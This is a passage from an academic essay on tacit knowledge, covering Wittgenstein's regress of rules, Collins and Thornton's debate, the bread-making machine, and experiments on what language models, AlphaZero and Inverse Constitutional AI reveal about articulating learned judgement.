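Gascoigne and Thornton also need to explain why people cannot codify everything they can show. Their answer comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, which Collins had used earlier to reach a different conclusion. The argument, which Collins calls the regress of rules, starts with a teacher who writes "2, 4, 6, 8" and asks a pupil to continue in the same way.

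1. The obvious answer is 10, 12, 14, 16. But "in the same way" does not rule out other answers, and a child who knows the chant might continue with "who do we appreciate?"
2. The teacher explains that the pupil should add 2 each time. Collins points out that the pupil could follow this instruction by writing another 2 on the end, to give 82, 822, 8222.
3. The teacher explains that "add" refers to arithmetic. The pupil now gets everything right up to 1000 but continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil sincerely replies that this is going on in the same way. Wittgenstein, who invented this pupil, suggests that he naturally takes the order to mean that the step grows by 2 after every thousand.
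4. The teacher can add another explanation, but it will consist of more words or more examples, and a pupil could misunderstand those as well.

In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton quotes Collins's summary: "Rules can never contain all the rules for their own application." Collins reasons that since people do know how to continue the series, there must be more to a rule than anyone can specify. Something unstated has to fill the gap between what the teacher explains and what the pupil understands. He calls it tacit knowledge and thinks people get it from their society, an idea he later developed into collective tacit knowledge.

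Thornton thinks Collins has adopted a view that Wittgenstein was criticising. Wittgenstein imagines an opponent who says that the teacher leaves the pupil to guess the essential thing. Wittgenstein answers, "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too." The teacher has no fuller version of the rule that the pupil never hears. If the pupil wonders which of two things the teacher meant, he can ask, and the teacher will tell him. Someone can always invent another interpretation, but that does not mean the pupil had one in mind or was in any doubt.

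McDowell concludes that people don't always have to interpret an expression of a rule before they can follow it, and that a successful explanation leaves no gap for an interpretation to fill. People who are used to signposts, for example, can see which way one points without first choosing between interpretations of it.

Collins and Thornton agree that someone new to arithmetic could hear everything the teacher says and still go wrong. Collins would say that the learner lacks some knowledge the teacher did not state, while Thornton would say that the teacher stated everything but the learner could not yet understand it. Either way, the learner needs more training, so the disagreement might not matter to a teacher.

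Thornton's reading fits ordinary lessons better, since most explanations succeed and teachers do not seem to be withholding anything. However, it explains little about how anyone gets "eyes to see". Collins at least offers a way to investigate this, by asking which communities a person has taken part in.

Dreyfus used a similar regress against early attempts to build artificial intelligence out of explicit rules. Suppose a programmer wants a computer to pick out a red square. The computer needs a rule for recognising squares, such as counting the sides, then one for recognising a side, and then one for finding the points that make it up. The programmer might say that the computer follows the lowest rules without further instructions. Dreyfus replied that one might as well say this about skilled behaviour at any level.

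But computers do stop the regress in this way. Lean's kernel can check each step of a proof without rules for applying its rules, because of how people built it. So the regress shows only that a person or machine must at some point apply a rule without consulting another one, not that machines cannot follow rules. People still have to decide whether the machine is doing what they meant, as Buzzard found with the definitions of the sporadic groups.

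### Whether they have changed the subject

Admirers of Polanyi have criticized Gascoigne and Thornton's account. Meek complains that they treat explicit knowledge as the ideal and then ask whether tacit knowledge can meet that standard. She thinks this reverses Polanyi's view, in which all knowing depends on clues that the knower relies on without attending to them. On that view, a statement cut off from anything tacit would not be knowledge. She compares such a statement to a hammer lying on a table instead of in a carpenter's hand.

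She may well be right about Polanyi, but Thornton's conclusion is close to Polanyi's. In his later essay, Thornton says that explicit knowledge always rests on tacit knowledge, because someone has to apply general terms to particular cases. He also has a reason not to simply adopt Polanyi's usage. He quotes a scholar sympathetic to Polanyi who lists nine kinds of thing that Polanyi's idea of the tacit covers, from automatic bodily processes to moods, expectations and grammar. We would have to consider each kind separately to say whether they are all permanently tacit.

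Turner's more damaging objection, in *Tacit Knowledge Meets Analytic Kantianism*, a review for the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2014), is that Gascoigne and Thornton have solved the problem by redefining its terms. When Susan points to John, Hannah learns to recognise a way of riding, but she does not acquire John's skill, which is what most people mean by tacit knowledge. Gascoigne and Thornton can say that people are able to articulate "all that we know" only because they do not count the rest as knowledge. They admit that their account makes most of Polanyi's examples largely irrelevant.

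Turner also doubts that concepts add anything to the explanation of a skill. Baseball players learn to throw by seeing where the ball goes and adjusting, and he argues that there is no observable difference between a throw that comes from habit and one that involves a concept. He is equally sceptical about drawing a sharp line between people and animals, and cites the primatologist Frans de Waal, who suggests that anyone with a dog would see that animals have intentions.

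Gascoigne and Thornton could answer that they never claimed pointing was enough, since they also require a skilled teacher and a pupil who is ready to learn, and they think that someone who knows how to do something can normally do it. But this answer makes Hannah's case harder for them. She could watch John for an hour, understand everything he shows her and still fall off. If knowing how to ride means being able to ride, she does not yet know how, even though John has shown her all he can. Either his demonstration left something out, or "articulating" a skill has to include the weeks of practice that follow.

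Their account therefore works best for skills that consist mainly of recognising something. Once a pupil can see which thickness the cook means, the pupil may have little else to learn about when to stop adding milk. The account works less well for balancing on a bicycle because, as Collins emphasised, the learner's nerves and muscles have to change.

One could also object that being able to talk about a skill is different from having it. A bystander who watches a cyclist and says, "This is how you do it," might be right without being able to ride, while the cyclist might be unable to explain anything. Describing a skill also takes practical ability, which cannot consist of more statements without restarting Ryle's regress. So the core of the skill does not seem to be a set of propositions, however much a teacher says about it.

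Gascoigne and Thornton can accept most of this. They use Ryle's argument themselves, and for McDowell a person uses the concept in the throw itself, not in a silent commentary on it. But then they cannot assume that people can articulate a skill just because it involves concepts. Someone might have a concept that shows only in what they do, and be bad at demonstrating it. We find out whether they can get it across by seeing whether anyone learns from them.

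This objection also blurs the line between codified and uncodified knowledge. A recipe that says "simmer gently" is useful only to a reader who knows roughly what simmering looks like. Every text depends somewhat on context, though a recipe can be useful in far more kitchens than the words "that slow".

### What is permanent about the barrier

Gascoigne and Thornton hold that tacit knowledge can never be codified, but that nothing in principle prevents people from conveying it. The regress of rules supports only a limited form of the claim about codifying. It shows that whatever rules people write, someone or something will have to apply them without a further rule. It does not follow that there is a particular judgement for which nobody could ever write a rule.

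The examples show how the uncodified part of a task can change. Cooks have written recipes for béchamel. A paint shop can now measure the light a sample reflects and mix a matching colour from the numbers, so a customer no longer needs to name the shade. Carlson pointed to the important part of each chick, and Biederman and Shiffrar then found a general rule about its shape. In each case, people replaced pointing at an example with something that others could use elsewhere. Somebody still has to judge whether the sauce is simmering, which part of a faded sample to measure, or whether a bead bulges. People could write rules for some of those judgements too, but applying the new rules would also take judgement.

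The regress also does not guarantee that people can codify every judgement, even one at a time. For some judgements, any accurate rule might be too long to use, or nobody might ever find one. Someone who claims that a particular judgement will always resist codification has to give reasons specific to that judgement, not just a general argument about rules.

Writing a recipe changes whether a beginner needs to find a cook who can show them how to make the dish. It does not change what that cook knows, just as building a robot that rides a bicycle does not change what a cyclist knows.

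### Recordings and labelled examples

A film of the cook at work is hard to place on either side of the distinction. The cook still says "that slow", and the film states nothing in general terms, so it does not codify the knowledge. But people can watch it in another country or after the cook has died, which is the main practical advantage of writing something down. Similarly, when a colour has no name, a customer can post a painted card to the shop and ask for "that shade" without going there.

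It seems reasonable to count a film as articulation in context that includes part of the context. A viewer can see the sauce thicken but cannot feel it drag on the spoon, and the camera may miss something the cook never thought to point out. More importantly, the viewer cannot ask questions. Wittgenstein's reply to his opponent relied on the pupil being able to ask what the teacher meant. A viewer who wrongly thinks the cook is judging the sauce's colour rather than its thickness may go on making that mistake. Films should therefore work better for people who have made a few sauces than for beginners. Researchers could test this by showing both groups the same film and tasting their sauces.

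A large set of labelled examples is a harder case. Suppose the cook marks each of a thousand photographs of sauces "ready" or "not ready". Each label conveys one judgement, much like pointing to the pan and saying "this is ready", but does not identify what to look at. Biederman's pictures of chicks were little use to him until Carlson circled the relevant spots.

Any set of examples also fits more than one rule. A list of the even numbers up to 1000 contains 500 correct examples, but Wittgenstein's pupil, who adds 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that, would have produced the same list. Extending it to 2000 would reveal his mistake, but not that of a pupil who starts adding 4 only after 2000. Similarly, if all the sauces marked "ready" happened to be in a copper pan, a learner might come to recognise copper instead of readiness. More examples, and more varied ones, rule out more mistakes, but they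 never leave only one possible rule.

People learn from examples anyway, because the same ways of continuing seem natural to most of them. Few children switch to adding 4 after 1000. Whether a set of examples articulates the cook's knowledge therefore depends partly on who or what is learning from it. If the learner goes on to judge new sauces as the cook would, the examples have served the same purpose as a demonstration. Anyone who trains an AI model on examples relies on it to continue them as intended.

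Examples can sometimes convey more than an explanation, as the expert tutors' conversations did in Cho and colleagues' study. Those conversations also made it possible to codify what the tutors had only shown.

A teacher can also make the examples more informative. An official who grades a hundred briefing notes shows a new colleague which ones are good. If the official also marks the paragraph where each weak note goes wrong, the colleague will know where to look.

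## The baker, the physicists and the language models

Engineers sometimes study an expert to build the expert's skill into a machine. In the late 1980s the Japanese company Matsushita Electric began selling a home bakery, a machine that kneads dough and bakes it into a loaf. The management writers Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made it famous in 1995 as an example of a company turning a master baker's tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge.

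### Teaching a machine to knead

Mondaca (2023) retells their story in *La máquina de hacer pan*. The first prototypes made poor bread, and the developers could not work out why. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the project, suggested watching an expert, so the team observed Osaka's best-known baker, who worked at the Osaka International Hotel. After a year, they noticed that the baker stretched the dough while twisting it. Tanaka's team described this to the engineers as a "twisting stretch". The phrase gave only a rough idea of the movement, and it took a year of trial and error to design a machine that reproduced it.

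In Nonaka and Takeuchi's account, the developers first picked up the baker's knowledge by spending time with the baker at work. They then put it into words using metaphors, and finally combined those words with engineering knowledge to produce a design and a manual.

Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested this account by making bread with and without a machine and comparing what people did each time. They concluded that the machine mimics only a few of the actions involved in making bread by hand and works because people supply the rest. People have to buy suitable flour, measure it, follow the manual and judge whether the loaf is decent. Collins and Ribeiro call the machine a "social prosthesis". An artificial leg cannot do everything a real leg does, but its wearer can walk because the rest of the body compensates.

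Nonaka and Takeuchi seem to be right about the kneading. The developers noticed the twist, named it and built a machine that reproduced it, much as Biederman and Shiffrar found the shape that separates male chicks from female ones. But kneading is only part of what a master baker knows. Collins later wrote that machines could take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable.

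Mondaca objects to the idea of capture for a different reason. Mondaca argues that a baker's skill depends on familiarity with the surroundings, which lets the baker see things in a certain way, such as seeing dough as ready, and that a designer cannot translate this into a machine without losing a substantial part of the skill. This may well be true of how bakers work. But a machine with sensors might respond to some of the same differences in the dough without seeing it as anything, so the argument does not show how good the machine's bread could be.

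### Salutes and greetings

Collins and Ribeiro's analysis relies on a distinction between two kinds of action, which Collins worked out with the philosopher Martin Kusch in 1998. A person can repeat what Collins calls a "mimeomorphic" action just by making the same movement again. Collins and Thorne give the example of a salute. What he calls a "polimorphic" action, such as a greeting, requires different movements in different social situations. Someone who repeats exactly the same greeting in the wrong setting may seem to be joking, hostile, mad or foreign.

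For example, an office worker might say "Good morning, how was your weekend?" to a colleague on Monday. If they meet again ten minutes later, a nod is enough. Repeating the question would no longer be a greeting, and the colleague might wonder what was wrong.

Kneading is close to the first kind. A machine that repeats the twisting stretch kneads the dough, no matter who will eat the bread. Judging the loaf is of the second kind, because the standard depends on the setting. A family might happily eat a lopsided loaf that a hotel would not serve, and a bread that looks like a failure in one country may be normal in another.

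A manufacturer can still write down a standard that a sensor could check, such as a loaf height of 12 centimetres, give or take one. But somebody has to decide whether 12 centimetres is right for these customers and when a shorter loaf would do just as well, and may have to decide again when tastes change.

According to Collins and Thorne, people perform actions of the first kind by trying to behave like a mechanism. This would explain why machines can replace people in these actions even though the people had tacit knowledge. It also means that an activity can become easier to mechanize without any advance in engineering, if people agree to do it more uniformly. For example, a bakery chain that sells the same loaf in every town has made its baking easier to mechanize.

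### Knowledge that belongs to a community

Collins thinks people can vary their actions in the right way because they have collective tacit knowledge (the kind he classes as strong), which they pick up by taking part in a community's life.

His main example is traffic. Amidon (2022), in *Troubling the Tacit*, quotes his complaint that Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart treated traffic as just another skill for a learner driver to master, like changing gear. Dealing with other drivers varies much more between countries than changing gear does. A driver who flashes their headlights may mean "after you" in one place and "get out of my way" in another. So a robot bicycle that balances perfectly could still be dangerous at a busy junction.

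Amidon also gives an example from research on firefighters. During a training exercise, a crew searching a building stopped several times, for 5 to 30 seconds each time. When they watched a silent film of the search, they could not explain the pauses and remembered moving continuously. Amidon then added the sound and found that they had stopped whenever their commander came on the radio. When the crew watched this version, they explained that they could not hear the radio while moving.

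The crew had also understood from the commander's call that a fresh team was about to replace them, although nobody had said so. They quickly agreed on a reply that would assure the commander they could finish the search. Amidon counts this shared understanding as collective tacit knowledge.

The crew could tell Amidon afterwards what they had understood, so this piece of knowledge could be put into words. Collins's claim has to be about the more general ability to keep interpreting such calls correctly in situations that nobody has described yet. A fire service could add the case to its training manual, but its crews would still have to recognise when a later call was similar enough, as the regress of rules suggests.

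In his 2011 reply to reviewers, Collins qualifies the claim that people cannot explicate this knowledge with the phrase "as far as we can foresee." He compares the social to gravity as Newton understood it, which nobody could see or touch but which had obvious effects. Newton could use gravity to explain the planets' orbits without being able to explain gravity itself. Collins likewise uses the social to explain what people can do, and leaves it to others to explain the social.

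His claim is therefore about present science, and he doesn't prove that a later explanation is impossible. The theorem of Bastounis and colleagues about mathematical prose is different, because no future discovery will produce the general procedure it rules out.

### Whether anything collective is involved

Turner doubts that a community knows anything beyond what its members know. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) argues that people routinely confuse the collective with the social. They claim that some fact belongs to a group as a whole, but their evidence shows only that individuals interact. Turner thinks Collins makes this mistake.

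Suppose a driver moves from Oslo to Naples and learns to cope with the traffic there after some months. Collins would say that she has absorbed something that the drivers of Naples know collectively. But she has dealt only with individual drivers, each with slightly different habits, and she may have adjusted to them even if they share no single body of knowledge.

Turner traces the confusion to the neo-Kantians, philosophers who popularised the idea that members of a group share presuppositions. They took a point about logic, that some statements make sense only if one presupposes others, and treated it as a fact about groups of people. To explain what Collins wants to explain, Turner would instead appeal to individuals' capacity to understand and interpret one another.

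According to Taber's *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Collins compares the people in a society to the neurones in a brain, and individuals to parasites that feed on what the society knows. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) writes that a person's fluency in a language depends on the society they live in, just as a thermometer's reading depends on the liquid around it.

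It counts in Collins's favour that a person's knowledge can go out of date while the person stays the same. Someone who comes home after thirty years abroad may find that their slang makes people smile. We naturally say that the language has changed. However, Turner could reply that the neighbours changed their habits, one by one, and that the emigrant was not there to adjust to them. Both descriptions fit what happened, and it is hard to think of an observation that would fit only one.

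The disagreement affects whether collective knowledge is permanently tacit. If Turner is right, a description of enough individuals and their dealings with each other would leave nothing out, so the barrier is the enormous size of the task. Collins would expect such a description to miss something. Since nobody can produce one, the two positions have the same consequences for now. Both imply that a newcomer learns by dealing with other people. Language models learn mainly from what people have written, so they are a test for both positions.

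### From written rules to training

Programmers who built the "expert systems" of the 1980s interviewed specialists and wrote down their answers as rules for a computer. Collins argues that this could never reproduce what people learn from a community, because the programmers were describing a society from outside. The rules also went out of date unless somebody kept revising them.

Neural networks avoid some of these problems because they learn from examples. Collins says they are undergoing "something much closer to human socialisation". Socialisation is his word for how people absorb a community's ways. He saw a small example on his own laptop. After he had typed a few sentences about an imaginary country called "typlop grubston", the predictive text began to complete the name, although nobody had given it a rule for doing so.

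Collins still sees a large difference in how people and models start learning. A child first learns to speak, and learns right from wrong, in a family. The child learns written language later, at school, and specialist knowledge after that. A language model has no family stage. Its training begins with text, most of the way through the school stage. Collins speculates that babies first grasp what truth is because their parents always call the same thing by the same name. A model trained on the internet is instead exposed to every possible opinion on every subject.

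Collins thinks this explains why ChatGPT made things up. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books as his. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other authors' titles. He then imagines a conscious baby who can read from birth and has the whole internet but no family. He thinks this baby would not form a stable picture of the world either, so the cause need not be a lack of consciousness. Developers try to correct this afterwards by having people rank a model's answers, which Collins regards as a kind of late upbringing.

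The explanation is hard to test because Collins can attribute any improvement to the people who corrected the models, and any books they still invent to their lack of a childhood. It also fits poorly with his own research on expertise. He and his colleagues hold that a person can learn to talk like a specialist, well enough to pass as one under questioning, by immersion in the specialists' language and without doing the practical work. If immersion in language can teach people this much, it should teach a model a good deal too. To answer this, Collins has to rely on the difference between speech and writing, and on the claim that people need an upbringing before they can learn a specialist language.

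### Seven reasons for ignoring a paper

Collins and Thorne try to show what speech adds by looking at how physicists decide what not to read. For a study they date to 2014, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. A physics professor had written it, and one of the group admitted that the paper was clear and professionally done. But they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to pursue it.

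Collins asked the physicists why and listed eight reasons. One was his own, that their training had directed their attention elsewhere. The physicists gave the other seven. They had not heard of the journal or the author, and they had not come across this article or anything like it by him. He had little record of achievement in science. The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of authors who cited one another. The physicists also mentioned something about the style, and they saw the paper as a typical cranky attack on relativity, a cause they considered long out of date.

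Collins and Thorne present almost all of this as collective tacit knowledge. Yet the physicists stated seven of the eight reasons as soon as somebody asked, so these reasons can evidently be put into words. The physicists did not say how much of each it takes to condemn a paper. Collins and Thorne imagine a formal index of how often authors cite themselves, but point out that nobody would know where to set the limit. They wonder whether their own paper, which cites Collins many times, would pass. The surgeons' list of steps for a colonoscopy had a similar gap.

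A fixed limit would also need exceptions. Physicists took the time to consider some extraordinary claims by Joseph Weber about his own detectors, partly because he had earned their respect. One physicist who rejected the fringe paper volunteered that he knew he might miss an unknown Einstein. So the same signs can count heavily against one author and hardly at all against another.

Researchers could test how well the list works without the limits by giving it to students who know some physics but nothing about this field and asking them to sort a pile of papers. Biederman and Shiffrar tested their rule about chicks in a similar way.

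Collins and Thorne think that physicists acquire such judgements mainly by talking in small, closed groups, which language models cannot join. They accept that a model might reach similar judgements from written sources. But they argue that a statistical measure of what the field takes seriously would also exclude every radical new idea at the start, when hardly anyone has written about it. New relational knowledge keeps appearing in a science at this same stage.

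Collins and Thorne do not consider the barrier permanent. Now that models are becoming able to handle speech, they can imagine one learning from physicists' conversations, as Collins did over 45 years. They expect that it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, which Collins also lacked. They also worry about who would control which conversations it learned from, since scientists are careful about whom they admit to them.

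### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also tested language models directly, using a well-known puzzle about a game show hosted by Monty Hall. One of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. The contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to B. The contestant should switch, because the chance that the car is in A is still 1/3, as it was at the start, so the chance that it is in B is now 2/3.

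In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT a variant of the Monty Hall problem in which the boxes had glass doors. ChatGPT still worked through the usual argument and recommended switching, although the contestant could have seen the prize through the glass. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right.

In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 language models a version of the game set after an apocalypse, with a few survivors as the players. All 20 recommended switching to B. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but only to say that it made no difference.

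Collins and Thorne also received 14 replies from people. They discarded two for giving no explanation and two for disputing the solution to the original puzzle. The other ten people all raised the possibility that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. In that case the contestant should stay with A, which holds a goat with probability 2/3, against 1/3 for B. One person proposed asking for box C, where a goat was already visible. However, two of the ten thought that the odds between A and B were even, a mistake the models avoided.

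The difference is striking, but the test was very small and the conditions were not quite equal. Collins and Thorne had just explained the original puzzle to the people, so the apocalypse would have stood out as the new part, whereas the models received only the question. The 20 models were also not all independent of one another, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Google's Gemini. The result describes models from the spring of 2025, which developers have since replaced with far more capable ones.

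It is also unclear what the models lacked. Collins and Thorne discuss overshadowing, a failure in which a familiar answer overwhelms the details of a question. For example, someone told GPT-4o that a dead cat was put in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's cat, which is alive when it goes in. Collins and Thorne accept that their own result might be another case of overshadowing. A model might give the standard solution to the puzzle but still recommend a goat over a car to a hungry survivor if asked directly. Collins and Thorne do not report asking the models this question. If the models would have answered it correctly, they had picked up the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it.

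Collins and Thorne expected models to solve the goat puzzle within a year or two. They argue that models often seem to get cleverer only because people have written more down, and their own paper would publish the answer. But a model that had become better at reasoning would also pass, so a pass could not show which explanation was right. A better test would give unpublished puzzles to both older and newer models. Collins had already tried something similar after ChatGPT solved the version with glass doors. He made the doors solid again and had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT dealt with this perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that they are puzzled by how it did so.

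Collins and Thorne also go too far when they write that language models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question. Axiom's agents found mistakes in the classification of finite simple groups that nobody had published, and proved a new theorem to get around one of them. Collins and Thorne could reply that they expect computers to be able to contribute to "hypernormal" science, their term for research in which people agree so completely on methods and assumptions that progress means solving one set puzzle after another. Formal proof fits that description well. But this reply would limit their claim to fields where people still disagree about what counts as a good answer.

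### Acquiring knowledge and stating it

The builders of expert systems had to state a rule before a computer could use it, so they could not give it knowledge that nobody could put into words. Training a language model removes this requirement. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models can encode "implicit rules" and cultural nuances from large amounts of text, though their internal workings are often opaque. If so, the models have acquired much of what Collins calls collective knowledge without joining any community.

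Their fluency is good evidence for this view. Collins himself treats a native language as something people acquire from their society, and he agrees that language models are brilliant at writing fluent English. They also adapt their writing to the occasion. A model can decline a wedding invitation from a former boss warmly but without being too familiar, and write quite differently to a cousin. Judged by its results, this looks like the skill of greeting people properly.

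Collins and Thorne reply that models mimic this understanding by statistical means. They call the models, at worst, "astonishingly convincing zombies" and decline to discuss whether models really understand anything. But they also say that they ask only how well machines can mimic people. By that standard, a well-judged letter counts in the models' favour, however they produced it. This leaves Collins's argument as a prediction that models will do worse where the relevant knowledge is new and people have so far only talked about it.

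Budding (2025) makes a more precise claim in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, arguing that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, although Davies denied that neural networks could. Roughly, on his definition, a system tacitly knows a rule or a fact if the same internal state causes all the behaviour that fits it. Suppose a model can name the capital of France, identify the country whose capital is Paris and plan a visit to the French parliament. It might use a separate mechanism for each task, or it might each time use the same internal representation of the fact that Paris is the capital. Only the second would count as tacit knowledge. Budding argues that certain features of the models' architecture satisfy Davies's conditions.

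This supports the idea that models can have knowledge that they do not express, but that knowledge is not the collective kind Collins describes. A machine could meet Davies's conditions without any contact with a society, and a person could be fully used to living in a society without anyone knowing whether their brain met those conditions. Budding's argument therefore cannot show whether models have learned to behave as a community would expect.

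Whether such a model would prove Collins wrong depends on what he means by making knowledge explicit. The Université de Lorraine's *Appel à contributions/ Call for Papers*, an invitation to discuss his book, takes "explicated" to mean "reproduced with a machine", which is close to what Collins calls mechanization. In that sense, a model that handled social situations as well as people do would have made collective knowledge explicit, and his prediction would have failed. But the model would bring nobody closer to stating that knowledge, much as training a network to balance a bicycle gave the engineers no readable rule for steering.

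If asked for its rules, the model would readily supply some. Turner (2012), writing about people in *Making the Tacit Explicit*, gives a reason to be careful with such answers. He rejects the idea that tacit knowledge consists of something like sentences, which we retrieve when we explain ourselves. He thinks we construct an explanation for a particular audience, using our sense of what that audience will understand. The physicists may have composed their seven reasons in this way, for a sociologist who wanted to know why they had put a paper aside. The reasons could still be accurate, even if the physicists did not retrieve them from a list in their heads.

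A model's explanation of its behaviour may likewise differ from the actual cause, which researchers have other ways of looking for inside the network. Suppose a journal trained a model on thousands of past decisions until the model set aside the same fringe papers as the specialists. The journal could copy the model and use it every day. But if an author asked how much self-citation was too much, the editors couldn't answer reliably because they never knew, and the model might not be able to either.

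## Turning learned judgement into written criteria

The journal's editors could still try to find out afterwards how much self-citation a paper can contain before their model sets it aside. They could look inside the network, or work out a rule by comparing the papers it set aside with those it kept. They could also ask the specialists to write down their criteria and see whether a grader who follows them reaches the same decisions. Researchers have tried versions of all these approaches, on chess, on people's choices between chatbot answers and on medical advice.

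### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. No expert had taught it, so researchers had no teacher to interview about what it knew. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still detected many human chess concepts in its network's activity. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have.

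AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied produces 16,384. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rated lower. They then looked for a list of weights, one for each number, that would give the preferred line the higher total at every step:

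v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's list of numbers after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the list for the inferior line, and v is the list of weights. Suppose each of the network's lists had only three numbers, with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 for the preferred line and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 for the inferior line. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would give totals of 0.9 and 0.3, so the first number alone would separate the two lines. Schut and colleagues favoured mostly zero weights because they wanted each concept to be concise.

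A list of weights found in this way might correspond to something chess players already have a name for, or it might apply to only one position. To see whether a concept was useful, Schut and colleagues tried to teach it to an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero. They collected positions that fitted the concept, trained the weaker version to imitate the final version's moves in some of them, and tested it on the rest. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. The teaching test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts, which did not match AlphaZero's games consistently better than they matched games between human grandmasters. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both tests.

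Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts, with each player working on three or four. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together.

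| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

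The players may have learned something less specific than the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising moves, a grandmaster might start looking for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that players at this level already search for unobvious ideas. They compared concept training with random positions when they taught the weaker program, but not when they taught the grandmasters. A larger study could test this by showing some players AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions.

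One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated the bishop to e3. This seemingly pointless detour left Black's king vulnerable because the pawn had advanced. A few moves later, White could give up the queen and still have the better position. With the pawn on its original square, White would have been lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the training and two of the four afterwards.

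Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of the pieces. This description would fit many chess games and would hardly help anyone find the bishop move. They admit that it is unclear exactly what the puzzles have in common, and that their method does not produce a written description. They could only connect the concept to ones that already have names, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces.

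In Gascoigne and Thornton's terms, the training articulated the concept without codifying it, much as the cook does by pointing to the pan. The list of weights is a less clear case, because a computer can use it to check whether any position fits the concept, as if it were written in a language that only machines can read. But the weights apply only to the numbers that AlphaZero's own network produces, so the list is useless without the network that the concept came from.

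Such networks may contain much more that chess players have no words for. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%.

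### Recovering principles from choices

Chess has an agreed test of success, which is winning the game. Chatbot developers have no such test for most answers, so they often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A model can learn to predict these choices even though nobody has said what makes one answer better than another.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a way to recover principles from such choices. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. Findeis and colleagues reverse this by starting with the judgements:

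1. A language model reads each pair of answers, sees which one the person chose, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and notes which answer the principle favours or that it is irrelevant.
4. The program discards principles that do not help to predict the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by how many more choices they get right than wrong, and keeps the best few, usually five.

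Findeis and colleagues tested a constitution by giving it to a language model and asking the model to predict choices that had not been used to write it. The pairs came from AlpacaEval, a collection in which four people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as correct. In the main test, the researchers derived the constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on another 65. They repeated this six times with different pairs.

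Language models already share most people's tastes, so a model might predict the choices well without help. The researchers therefore ran a second test with every choice reversed, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. Guessing would score 50% in either test.

| Model and test | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original choices | 72.6% | 68.5% |
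| GPT-4o, reversed choices | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original choices | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reversed choices | 35.9% | 39.5% |

A few sentences raised GPT-4o's score on the reversed choices by almost 40 points. A larger test used 324 pairs to write the constitution and 324 to test it, and the score rose from 34% to 61%.

However, this gives the sentences too much credit. Reversing GPT-4o's own verdicts would have scored 72.3%, which is better than the constitution's score. The principles may have worked largely by signalling that the model should prefer bad answers, without specifying which answers were bad. Findeis and colleagues similarly suggest that a few principles of this kind can bring out an "opposite persona" in the model. If so, the model was still relying on a learned sense of quality that the constitution did not state.

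The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo also show that a constitution's usefulness depends heavily on the model reading it. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the same constitutions as GPT-4o, but did worse than guessing on the reversed choices. Two of Anthropic's Claude models made better use of a constitution that GPT-4o had written, though they did not do as well as GPT-4o itself. Duguid raised the same problem about codebooks, which are useful only to someone who can understand them.

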